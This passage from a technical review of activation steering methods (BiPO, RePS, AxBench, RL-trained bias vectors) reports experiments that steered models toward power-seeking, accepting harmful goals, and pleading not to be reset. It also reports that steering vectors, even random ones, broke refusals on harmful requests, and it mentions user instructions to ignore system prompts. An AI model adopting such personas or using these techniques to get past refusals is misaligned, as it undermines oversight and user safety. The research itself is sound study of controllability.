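where $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and says whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector, at every input token of one chosen layer. The loss for one example is

$$\ell(\mathbf{v}) = -\log \sigma\Bigl(d\,\beta\,\bigl[\Delta_d(r_T)-\Delta_d(r_O)\bigr]\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference in square brackets is how far the vector has moved the model's preference towards the target answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to 1.

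Suppose that adding the vector raises the target answer's log-probability by 4 and lowers the opposite answer's by 6, making the target about 55 times as likely as before and the opposite about 400 times less likely. The difference is 10, and with Cao and colleagues' setting of $\beta=0.1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)\approx 0.313$. With no vector, both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.693$. Subtracting the same vector means $d=-1$. If this has the mirror-image effect, lowering the target by 4 and raising the opposite by 6, the difference is $-10$. Multiplying by $d$ turns it back into 10, so the loss is again 0.313.

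The loss depends only on the difference, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the opposite answer's log-probability falls further. A drop of 4 for the target and 14 for the opposite gives the same loss of 0.313. The model might then write something that resembles neither answer. Dunefsky and Cohan's promotion loss $\mathcal{L}_+$ avoids this problem because it depends only on the target answer's probability.

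The constant $\beta$ sets how far the vector can move the model before the loss flattens out. At $\beta=1$, a difference of 10 would bring the loss down to 0.00005, and training would nearly stop. At $\beta=0.1$, the difference has to reach about 50 before the loss falls below 0.01. The difference is computed from log-probabilities of whole answers, which add up over tokens, so a change of 50 over a 100-token answer is half a unit per token.

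The original model's probabilities don't depend on $\mathbf{v}$, so they only set the starting point, and the loss for every pair starts at 0.693 however unlikely its target answer was. If the original model gives the opposite answer a log-probability 60 higher than the target answer, a shift of 50 towards the target brings the loss close to zero, but the opposite answer's log-probability is still 10 higher. This fits the suspicion of Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, that the comparison with the original model holds BiPO back when the wanted behaviour is very unusual.

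### Why the sign is random

The later layers are not linear, so subtracting a vector trained only in the positive direction may not reverse the effect of adding it. Cao and colleagues therefore draw $d$ at random during training.

Training in both directions changes which vector has the lowest loss. Suppose one vector moves the preference by 10 towards the target when added, but also by 2 towards the target when subtracted. Its two losses are 0.313 and 0.798, an average of 0.56. A weaker vector that moves the preference by 6 towards the target when added and by 6 away from it when subtracted has an average loss of 0.44, so training would produce the weaker, symmetric one. This suits a researcher who wants to steer in both directions, but someone who only ever adds the vector may lose some strength in exchange for a reverse effect they don't need.

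Training starts from a vector of zeros. At each step, the procedure:

1. draws a batch of four question-and-answer pairs,
2. draws $d$ as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance,
3. runs the model on both answers of each pair, with and without the vector, and computes the average loss,
4. updates the vector with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent.

Cao and colleagues trained the persona vectors for Llama with 20 passes through the data. The power-seeking set has 642 pairs, so training took roughly 3,200 updates and about 25,700 forward passes on answers with the vector applied, each followed by a backward pass. CAA would need 1,284 forward passes for the same number of pairs. BiPO's training fitted on a single A100 GPU, so the extra computation is small compared with fine-tuning.

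### Results on Llama 2 and Mistral

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They compared it with CAA and with Freeform, a method by Wang and Shu that subtracts activations on pairs of free-form texts. Each method used one layer, and for BiPO they chose the layer that worked best for CAA (15 on Llama, 13 on Mistral). This choice if anything favours CAA, although in a separate check on Llama, layer 15 was also the best for BiPO.

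The main test covered four personas: seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and agreeing to new goals that would make the model less helpful, harmless and honest. For each persona, the steered model answered between 82 and 200 new open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 4. For power-seeking, 1 means the model rejects the power on offer, 2 is neutral, 3 means it accepts within ethical limits, and 4 means it accepts without regard to ethics.

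On both models and all four personas, BiPO covered a wider range of scores than either baseline. At strength 1, the power-seeking vector raised Llama's average score from 1.67 to 2.38, which is still nearer to neutral than to ambitious. At strength −1, it lowered the average to 1.20. In the published examples, doubling the strength has a more visible effect. When asked whether it would want to become President of the United States, the model stayed noncommittal at strength 1 and said it definitely would at strength 2.

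TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Cao and colleagues trained on 327 of them and tested on 409. CAA and Freeform hardly changed accuracy, while BiPO improved it substantially on Llama and also raised it on Mistral. They also trained a vector on 700 pairs of honest and made-up answers. Adding this vector made Llama agree that NATO is a multinational rock band founded in 1949, and subtracting it made Llama correct the question. On Mistral, CAA could make the model invent more but had trouble making it invent less.

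The gap was widest on harmful requests, where Llama answered 73% with the BiPO vector added and 0% with CAA's.

To look for side effects, Cao and colleagues tested the steered models on 30 questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects. Llama's accuracy was 45.9% without a vector and between 45.4% and 46.0% with any of the four persona vectors at strength 1 or −1. Mistral's was 57.3% without a vector and between 56.1% and 58.5% with one. With 1,710 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, which could explain all of these differences.

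### Adding vectors and moving them between models

Cao and colleagues also added two vectors at once, which would be useful for setting several traits independently. The scores below are Llama's averages on the 1-to-4 scale, with each vector at strength 1.

| Behaviour scored | No vector | Its own vector | Its own vector plus a second | Second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 | Wealth-seeking |
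| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 | Power-seeking |
| Accepting harmful new goals | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 | Hallucination |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 | Accepting harmful new goals |

Adding the second vector strengthened every behaviour. Cao and colleagues describe this as synergy, which makes sense for power and wealth because the two traits overlap. The effect of the vector for accepting new goals on hallucination is more surprising. This vector raises the score for its own behaviour only from 1.50 to 1.62, yet it adds 0.6 to the score for hallucination. A possible explanation is that both vectors partly encode a general tendency to agree, which would raise both scores. The published example for new goals ends by asking for the model's consent, and the one for hallucination asks it to confirm a false claim. If so, the vectors don't control their behaviours independently.

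The persona vectors trained on Llama 2-7B-Chat also steered two related models when added to them unchanged. Vicuna-7B is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on user-shared conversations, and Llama2-Chinese-7b-Chat is Llama 2-7B-Chat with LoRA training on Chinese instructions. In the Chinese model, the vectors worked on questions in Chinese although every training pair was in English. Both models descend from the same weights, so their internal coordinates probably still match closely. Kim and Han needed a mapping between models because their models came from different families.

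Cao and colleagues also compared BiPO with DPO by using DPO to train a LoRA on the power-seeking pairs, then scaling the LoRA by a range of positive and negative multipliers. The BiPO vector gave a much wider range of control. However, the LoRA had only 2 passes over the data, and ordinary DPO doesn't randomly flip the sign during training as BiPO does, so the LoRA was never trained to work with a negative multiplier.

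### How fair the comparison with CAA is

BiPO was trained and mainly tested on full written answers, while CAA's vectors came from single letters. Part of BiPO's lead may therefore come from training on data that resemble the test. The Freeform baseline partly eases this concern, since it subtracts activations on free text and also did worse than BiPO. But Freeform is only one way to extract a vector by subtraction, and the persona-vector method had not yet been published.

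Using GPT-4 as the judge raises a related problem. For each question, the scoring instructions included sample answers worth 4 and 1, both from the dataset that supplied BiPO's training pairs. A vector that had picked up the phrasing of those answers, as well as their attitude, would score well when GPT-4 compared its outputs with the samples. Human raters or a second judge would have helped.

Cao and colleagues also report MMLU, their check for side effects, only at strengths 1 and −1, where the personas change moderately, while several of their more striking examples use strength 2. At that strength, the survival vector made Llama write stage directions describing sobs between pleas not to be reset. Multiple-choice questions would hardly detect this change, though a user would notice it. Strength 1 also isn't comparable across methods, because training sets a vector's length as well as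 its direction.

The largest doubt is whether BiPO's results extend beyond the two models tested, which both had 7 billion parameters and dated from 2023. Turner, who worked on activation addition, and Kurzeja later tried BiPO on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. On the first version, it raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and mostly preserved other abilities. On the updated version, prompting worked much better and BiPO no longer beat it, so they ended the project. They add that TruthfulQA might not measure truthfulness, which also weakens the positive result on Llama.

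### A BiPO vector in experiments with people

Persona control has held up better on a larger model. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what happens to people who talk for weeks with an AI that tries to befriend them. They needed a chatbot whose friendliness they could set by degrees and which participants couldn't talk out of its assigned manner. A steering vector seemed to offer both, whereas a written instruction is coarser and a user can override it. Kirk and colleagues don't argue for BiPO over CAA, though BiPO's random sign suits a study that needs both a cold and a warm chatbot.

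Kirk and colleagues defined relationship-seeking as signs of a humanlike personality (humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) and attempts to build a bond, such as the model sharing more about itself over time. Three language models wrote the training cases, and another graded them and discarded about a tenth. The dataset included multi-turn conversations, with a separate example made from each assistant turn. This gave 15,896 training pairs, about 25 times as many as Cao and colleagues had for power-seeking, and 245 test pairs.

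Kirk and colleagues then trained 32 vectors on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the larger model they tried nine layers between 9 and 41, and they saved vectors after 10, 15 and 20 passes over the data. In a rough first screening of strengths from −20 to 20, the models were stable between −2 and 2. Within that range, GPT-4o scored the steered answers for relationship-seeking and coherence and ranked them in pairs, giving 1.2 million scores in all. Looking for the best balance between a steep response to strength and little loss of coherence, they chose layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model, after 10 passes. As in the smaller models, the best layer was in the middle of the network.

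Each extra unit of steering strength raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10, so the range used afterward, from −1 to 1, corresponds to a difference of nearly 5 points. Prompts asking for matching levels of friendliness shifted the score by 0.78 points per unit for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures compare a steered Llama with prompted versions of other models, and they depend on which prompt counts as equal to which strength, so they don't establish that steering is three times stronger than prompting.

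The steered model's resistance to users' demands is easier to interpret. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who demanded a change of manner halfway through a conversation. The prompted models' scores dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while the steered model's shifted by less than 0.25. However, the steered model was tested at strength 1.5 or −1.5, beyond the range used with participants, and a model at 0.5 may change its manner more easily.

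In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose linearly with steering strength, while ratings of its coherence showed no significant trend. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk every weekday for four weeks with a model at one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). A strength of 0.5 produced the most engagement and attachment, and participants found full strength somewhat off-putting. They initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants' sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew, and a month of use brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health. A study that only prompted the model to be "warm" or "cold" could easily have missed the peak at 0.5.

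Sycophancy also rose steadily with the vector's strength, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, although most of 12 standard benchmarks stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model at strengths between −1 and 1. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to agreement rather than warmth. Training on preference pairs can't separate the two if the warmer answers are also the more agreeable ones, and subtraction on the same pairs would probably have the same problem. Kirk and colleagues report no CAA vector for comparison, so their study shows that BiPO can finely control a 70-billion-parameter model but not that the training was necessary.

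## Trained vectors, difference of means and prompting on AxBench

The BiPO experiments covered only a few behaviours and rival methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same hundreds of concepts. Later papers on trained vectors often report scores on this benchmark, so their methods can at least be compared.

### Concepts, data and scoring

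The concepts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained without labels to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a very large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and can be used as a steering vector. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia has short machine-written descriptions of many of the features. Wu, Arora and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. Typical concepts are references to the Golden Gate Bridge or terms related to apple trees.

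Each concept has 144 training examples. In 72 of them, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and works the concept into its answer. The other 72, which all concepts share, are Gemma's ordinary answers to different instructions.

For the test, the steered model answers ten general requests in at most 128 tokens each. A language model then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

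$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the rest scores 1.5. A perfect answer without the concept scores 0, and so does a page about bridges that ignores the question.

For each concept, AxBench tests every vector at 14 strengths on ten requests, which takes 140 answers per vector. It uses five of the requests to choose the best strength and the other five to score the vector. Five requests are few for choosing a strength, which probably matters most for vectors that work only in a narrow range of strengths. Prompting has no strength to tune. A language model writes a steering prompt for the concept, which goes before the request.

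### The original scores

AxBench includes two kinds of trained vector. Both use the language-modelling loss, which is Dunefsky and Cohan's promotion loss applied to 72 answers instead of one. The supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained on this loss directly and added at a fixed strength of 1 during training. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, sets the strength for each text according to how strongly its activations already point along the vector, so the same direction is trained both to detect the concept and to produce it.

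| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations in several layers) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
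| Linear classifier's weights | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SSV | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Among the single vectors, ReFT-r1 has the highest average score, 0.543, more than twice the 0.239 for difference of means. SSV has the lowest, 0.026, although it and ReFT-r1 are both trained on outputs with nearly the same loss.

The difference of means did much better on a second task, detecting whether a text contains the concept. It scored 0.942, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, about the same as the linear classifier and ReFT-r1. So, as in the two-dimensional example, the direction that best detects a concept need not be the one that best produces it.

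The training data may also have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma the negative ones, so the mean difference includes whatever distinguishes the two writers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, rebuilt the data with one model writing both answers to the same instruction. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the difference of means then raised the concept rating by 0.31 points and a vector trained with the language-modelling loss raised it by 0.71, so the use of two writers explains little of the gap.

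The original score for SAE features was probably too low. Wu, Arora and colleagues warn that the automatic feature descriptions favour single words over abstract ideas, and a feature with a wrong description steers the model towards the wrong concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and with those labels SAE steering came close to LoRA's score. Prompting still did better, though they note that it is hardly a neutral baseline because chat models have been trained to follow instructions.

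### The language-modelling loss, BiPO and RePS

Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that the training objective was limiting how well trained vectors performed. They compared the language-modelling loss with two preference losses, BiPO and a new one called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). For the preference losses, they paired each answer containing the concept, $y^c$, with an ordinary answer $y$ to the same instruction $x$, which gave 72 pairs per concept.

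RePS drops BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model, because the answers wanted in concept steering are strange by design. A reply to a programming question that brings in the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is very unlikely under the original model. RePS scores the steered probabilities themselves. When the vector is added at strength $f$, it computes

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log P(y^c\mid x; f\mathbf{v}) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log P(y\mid x; f\mathbf{v}),$$

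where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$ and $\beta^{+}=\max\bigl(\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y^c\mid x),\,1\bigr)$. The original model thus still has a part in the loss, but only through the weight $\beta^{+}$, which grows as the concept answer becomes less likely without steering.

BiPO treats removal as the mirror image of addition and simply subtracts the vector. RePS removes a concept by deleting whatever part of the activation $\mathbf{h}$ points along $\mathbf{v}$:

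$$\mathbf{h} - \frac{\max(0,\ \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}.$$

With $\mathbf{v}=(0,1)$, the activation (3, 2) becomes (3, 0), while (3, −2) stays as it is because it contains nothing to remove. Subtraction would push both further down. With the direction deleted, the ordinary answer should win:

$$\Delta^{-} = \frac{\beta^{-}}{|y|}\log P(y\mid x; \text{deleted}) - \frac{1}{|y^c|}\log P(y^c\mid x; \text{deleted}),$$

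where $\beta^{-}$ is $\beta^{+}$ with the two answers swapped. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+})-\log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$.

The two halves of the loss can differ greatly in size, as a made-up example shows. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, and the unsteered model gives them log-probabilities of −50 (ordinary) and −150 (with the concept). Then $\beta^{+}=100$ and $\beta^{-}=1$. If the vector raises the concept answer to −0.8 per token and lowers the ordinary one to −1.5, then $\Delta^{+}=-80+1.5=-78.5$ and the loss for adding is about 78.5, nearly all of it from the concept answer. If deletion leaves the original probabilities in place, $\Delta^{-}=-0.5+1.5=1$ and the loss for removing is 0.31. On very unlikely concepts, RePS as published should therefore behave much like a heavily weighted language-modelling loss. Wu, Yu and colleagues leave open why it does better than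 a language-modelling loss.

They also changed training to draw the strength $f$ at random from a preset list at each step, for the language-modelling loss as well as for RePS, so the vector learned to work over a range of strengths. The table gives the scores for single vectors. The Gemma 3 scores cover only 100 concepts, with answers of up to 768 tokens, so they aren't comparable with the Gemma 2 scores.

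| Vector or baseline | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Language-modelling loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |

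RePS scores 7% to 14% higher than the language-modelling loss on Gemma 2, but only 1% to 3% higher on Gemma 3. It outscores prompting at layer 10 of the smallest model. It reaches 58% of prompting's score at layer 31 of the 9B model and about 83% in the other four settings, so the gap between RePS and prompting doesn't close as models grow.

BiPO does no better than difference of means on AxBench, although it clearly beat difference of means on personas. This could be because BiPO's loss flattens out before a very unlikely answer becomes likely, and adopting a persona requires a smaller shift than mentioning an apple tree in a programming answer.

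A single vector also beat methods with more parameters on the larger models. On Gemma 3 27B, a vector trained with RePS scored 1.269, against 0.982 for LoRA and 0.436 for LoReFT, both applied at four layers. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that a longer hyperparameter search would have improved both, although they had already done 168 tuning runs for each combination of method and loss on the Gemma 3 models.

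For suppression, they rewrote the requests to call for the concept, applied the vector at negative strengths and reversed the concept rating. A system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept scored highest at every model size. It scored 1.447 against 1.100 for RePS at layer 20 of the 9B model, and 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model. RePS scored higher than the language-modelling loss on Gemma 3 and slightly lower on Gemma 2.

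The ranking changed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On 20 concepts that were rules about the form of the answer, the prompt's score fell to 0.561 on the 9B model and 0.275 on the 27B, while the RePS vector scored 0.952 (at layer 20) and 0.734. Larger models follow instructions better, including instructions to ignore earlier ones. Users cannot turn off a vector by instructing the model, which Kirk and colleagues also found with simulated users. Still, the attack was designed against written rules, so it is a weaker test of the vector.

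### Adding the vector to the prompt only

RePS still needs a separate search for the best strength of each vector. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed to eliminate both this search and the damage that constant steering does to the text.

To avoid the search, they train the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $\mathbf{v}$. This is difficult because the model receives only the product $\alpha\mathbf{v}$, and a training step can change either factor. The usual optimizer, Adam, moves each number by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. For example, in a model with 2,500 entries per token, the entries of $\mathbf{v}$ might start around 0.02 and the strength around 50, so that the entries of the product are around 1. With a learning rate of 0.02 for both, a step in $\mathbf{v}$ changes an entry of the product by 50 × 0.02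 = 1, but a step in $\alpha$ changes it by only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the strength would barely change during training. Bao and colleagues derive that the two learning rates should be inversely proportional, and that the rate for the strength should grow as the square root of the model's width. The exact values still need tuning, but only once for each model and layer.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, training with the language-modelling loss gives 0.024 with a fixed strength, 0.788 with random strengths and 0.821 with a trained one. For RePS, moving from random to trained strengths made almost no difference there (0.892 against 0.886). SSV's last place in the original table was therefore mostly due to how its strength was handled.

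Bao and colleagues also change where the vector is added. A model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token, which it uses through attention while generating the answer. Ordinary steering adds the vector to every token in both phases. Bao and colleagues add theirs only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, so it affects the answer only through the stored results. Steering the whole prompt made the concept more prominent but lowered the overall score. A vector trained for all tokens can't simply be reused on these four, because the best directions differ.

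They tested whether steering hurt performance on tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, short versions of MMLU and of a set of school arithmetic problems. The vectors in this table all use the preference loss and trained strengths.

| Setting | Gemma 2 2B: AxBench / MMLU / arithmetic | Gemma 2 9B: AxBench / MMLU / arithmetic | Qwen2.5-32B: AxBench / MMLU / arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – / 54% / 79% | – / 74% / 93% | – / 74% / 97% |
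| Prompting | 0.698 / 54% / 61% | 1.075 / 62% / 89% | 1.060 / 64% / 93% |
| Vector on all tokens | 0.769 / 38% / 6% | 0.886 / 41% / 4% | 0.982 / 39% / 7% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.803 / 51% / 50% | 0.905 / 56% / 67% | 1.102 / 59% / 79% |

A vector with a respectable AxBench score can thus destroy a model's ability to do arithmetic. Bringing in the concept doesn't alone cause this, since a prompted Gemma 2 9B includes the concept and still solves 89% of the problems. Prompt-only steering avoids much of this damage, and on two of the three models it also beats prompting on AxBench, but prompting did less harm on both exams for all three.

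Steering only four prompt tokens can have less effect when the prompt is long. On the arithmetic prompts, which run to about 1,000 tokens against 13 to 21 in the ordinary test, the prompt-only vector brought out the concept less well than the all-token vector on both Gemma models (0.58 against 0.75 on the 9B). On Qwen it did better (1.08 against 0.90). When requests asked the model to leave the concept out, all-token vectors at full strength were the most resistant and prompting the least.

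### High scores and their side effects

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, beat prompting on both Gemma 2 models with a steering method trained to imitate it. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt shifts some tokens a lot and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary vector shifts every token equally. So they trained a direction for each layer, and a small gate that sets the strength at each token, to reproduce the prompted activations. At layer 20, this scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The gain came from answers expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

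The same imitation can also be done with one constant vector at one layer, which scores 0.903 on the 9B model but only 0.311 on the 2B. If the training objective counted errors only at the steered layer, Im and Li's theorem would apply, and the best constant vector would be the mean difference between prompted and unprompted activations. But the objective also counts errors in all later layers, so the vector has to be trained.

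Leads like these are hard to interpret because an answer can score well despite serious flaws. An answer rated 2 for the concept, but with noticeable language errors and only a loose connection to the request, gets 1.2, which is more than prompting's average on Gemma 2. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored several methods while requiring minimum ratings for fluency and relevance. Scores fell sharply once the minimum exceeded 1.2 out of 2, and the methods with the strongest effects lost the most.

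Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods for a broader set of side effects, including changes in reading comprehension, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method brought out the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised the concept rating on the 9B model by 1.30 points, with an average loss of 12% of the scale on the side-effect measures. Learned methods generally gave a better trade-off than extracted ones, which fits the original ranking.

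They also tested whether the methods generalized from English requests to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. On the 2B model, prompting kept all of its gain in overall score, ReFT-r1 66%, RePS 57% and the difference of means 46%. The RePS vector brought out the concept almost as strongly as in English, but it lowered relevance by 0.82 points, compared with 0.48 in English. The difference of means kept a large share of its effect with only a few examples, while ReFT-r1 needed many more.

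GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers for the trained vectors and also rates the outputs, so a vector that has picked up its phrasing may score higher than one that expresses the same concept differently. This bias is unlikely to explain the ranking, because trained vectors still came out ahead when Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training answers and kept GPT-4o-mini as judge. None of these studies checked the individual scores against human raters.

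### From topics to dispositions

Success on AxBench isn't direct evidence that a method works on the behaviours people want to steer for safety, such as honesty and sycophancy. A judge can see whether a text mentions apple trees, but honesty shows only where the model could have deceived. A topic vector also has to add content that doesn't belong in the answer, while a sycophancy vector changes which of several natural answers the model gives.

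In their tests on character traits, Heyman and Vandeputte used the persona-vector procedure for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted each vector's strength until the text's coherence was 80 out of 100. The trait scores below are averages over the three traits.

| Single-layer vector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
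| Language-modelling loss | 72.5 | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Imitation of prompted activations | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |

Trained vectors score much higher than the difference of means on the two Llama models but no higher on Qwen. But if the text has to be as coherent as prompted text, the difference of means falls to 34.8 on Qwen and the language-modelling vector to 51.8, so which vector scores higher depends on how much incoherence the researcher accepts. At that level of coherence, prompting scores 71.6 on Qwen and above 90 on the Llama models, far ahead of all the single-layer vectors.

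Difference of means did better on formatting rules. Gemma 2 2B's compliance was 10.6% without steering, 10.7% with a vector trained on the language-modelling loss, and 39.1% with a method based on the difference of means. However, that method sets its strength separately for each input, while Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the trained vector's strength at 1, so the trained vector may have the same problem as SSV.

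The advantage of optimization also looks smaller when the target is a thinking skill rather than a topic or trait. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applied AxBench's scoring to the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that teachers use. For answers at the "understand" level, its optimized method scored 0.950 and CAA scored 0.752.

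*Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares steering vectors to prompted instructions on tasks closer to practical use than AxBench's synthetic concepts. It tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct on power- and wealth-seeking personas, emotions, jailbreaking, factual questions and toxicity. All the vectors came from activations alone, through mean differences, principal components or a linear classifier, so the study covers extracted vectors but not trained ones.

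The instruction clearly beat the best vector on personas, with 86% success against 58.5%, and on emotions, with 69% against 53%. It also led on toxicity, by 62% to 48%, while results on factual questions changed little. On jailbreaking, the instruction never got past the model's refusals, while the classifier's vector did so 66% of the time. But a random vector did so 82.5% of the time, so the classifier's result is little evidence that the steering vectors found a meaningful direction. Disturbing the activations may be enough to break a refusal.

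The mean difference and the first principal component of the differences have identical scores on all five types of task. This is unlikely for two separate methods and may be a mistake in the code or the table. A mistake here would matter because these are the baselines closest to CAA, and on personas they score 1.5%, below the unsteered model's 16.5%.

Guardieiro and colleagues' own method keeps the instruction and makes the model attend to it more. In every layer, it multiplies the attention to the instruction's tokens by a constant between 2 and 20, then rescales so the total stays the same. If the instruction received 10% of the attention, a multiplier of 10 would raise its share to about 53%. The method reached 92.5% on personas, 87% on emotions and 78% on jailbreaking, and it lost far less fluency than the vectors did as their strength increased.

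## Vectors trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

AxBench's trained vectors learned from answers written by another language model, and BiPO's from written pairs. For some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known results, it is much easier to check an answer than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning suits these tasks because the model writes its own attempts and training needs only a score for each one. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors this way in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*.

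Developers make reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 by fine-tuning a pretrained model with reinforcement learning. Some developers hold that this training creates new abilities, such as self-reflection. Sinii and colleagues wanted to test whether it mostly strengthens abilities the pretrained model already has, as they suspected. If it does, adding fixed vectors to the frozen model should produce most of the improvement.

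### One vector per layer

They put a trainable vector at the end of every layer and kept all the original weights fixed. The model, with its current vectors, writes several solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer inside a box (the LaTeX command for boxed text) and 0 otherwise. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward of solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $b(x)$ for the average reward of all solutions to that problem, training follows the gradient

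$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla\log P(y\mid x)\bigr],$$

taken with respect to the vectors only. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Training then makes the 4 more likely and the 12 less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect. The method can therefore only build on solutions that the model already writes some of the time.

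Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the vector for each layer has 4,096 entries, so the vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total. Sinii and colleagues report that this is about 0.0016% of the model's parameters.

The experiments used four models, trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The vectors were compared with full fine-tuning and with a small LoRA, using the same reward throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions, averaged over eight attempts per problem, for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

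| Dataset and model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Vectors | Share of full gain (vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 94% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 88% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 92% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 100% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 116% |
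| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 65.3 | 88% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 80% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 92% |

LoRA beat the vectors in six of the eight cases, usually by 2 to 6 points. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control, since a LoRA's contribution to the residual stream depends on the input, while a vector adds the same thing every time.

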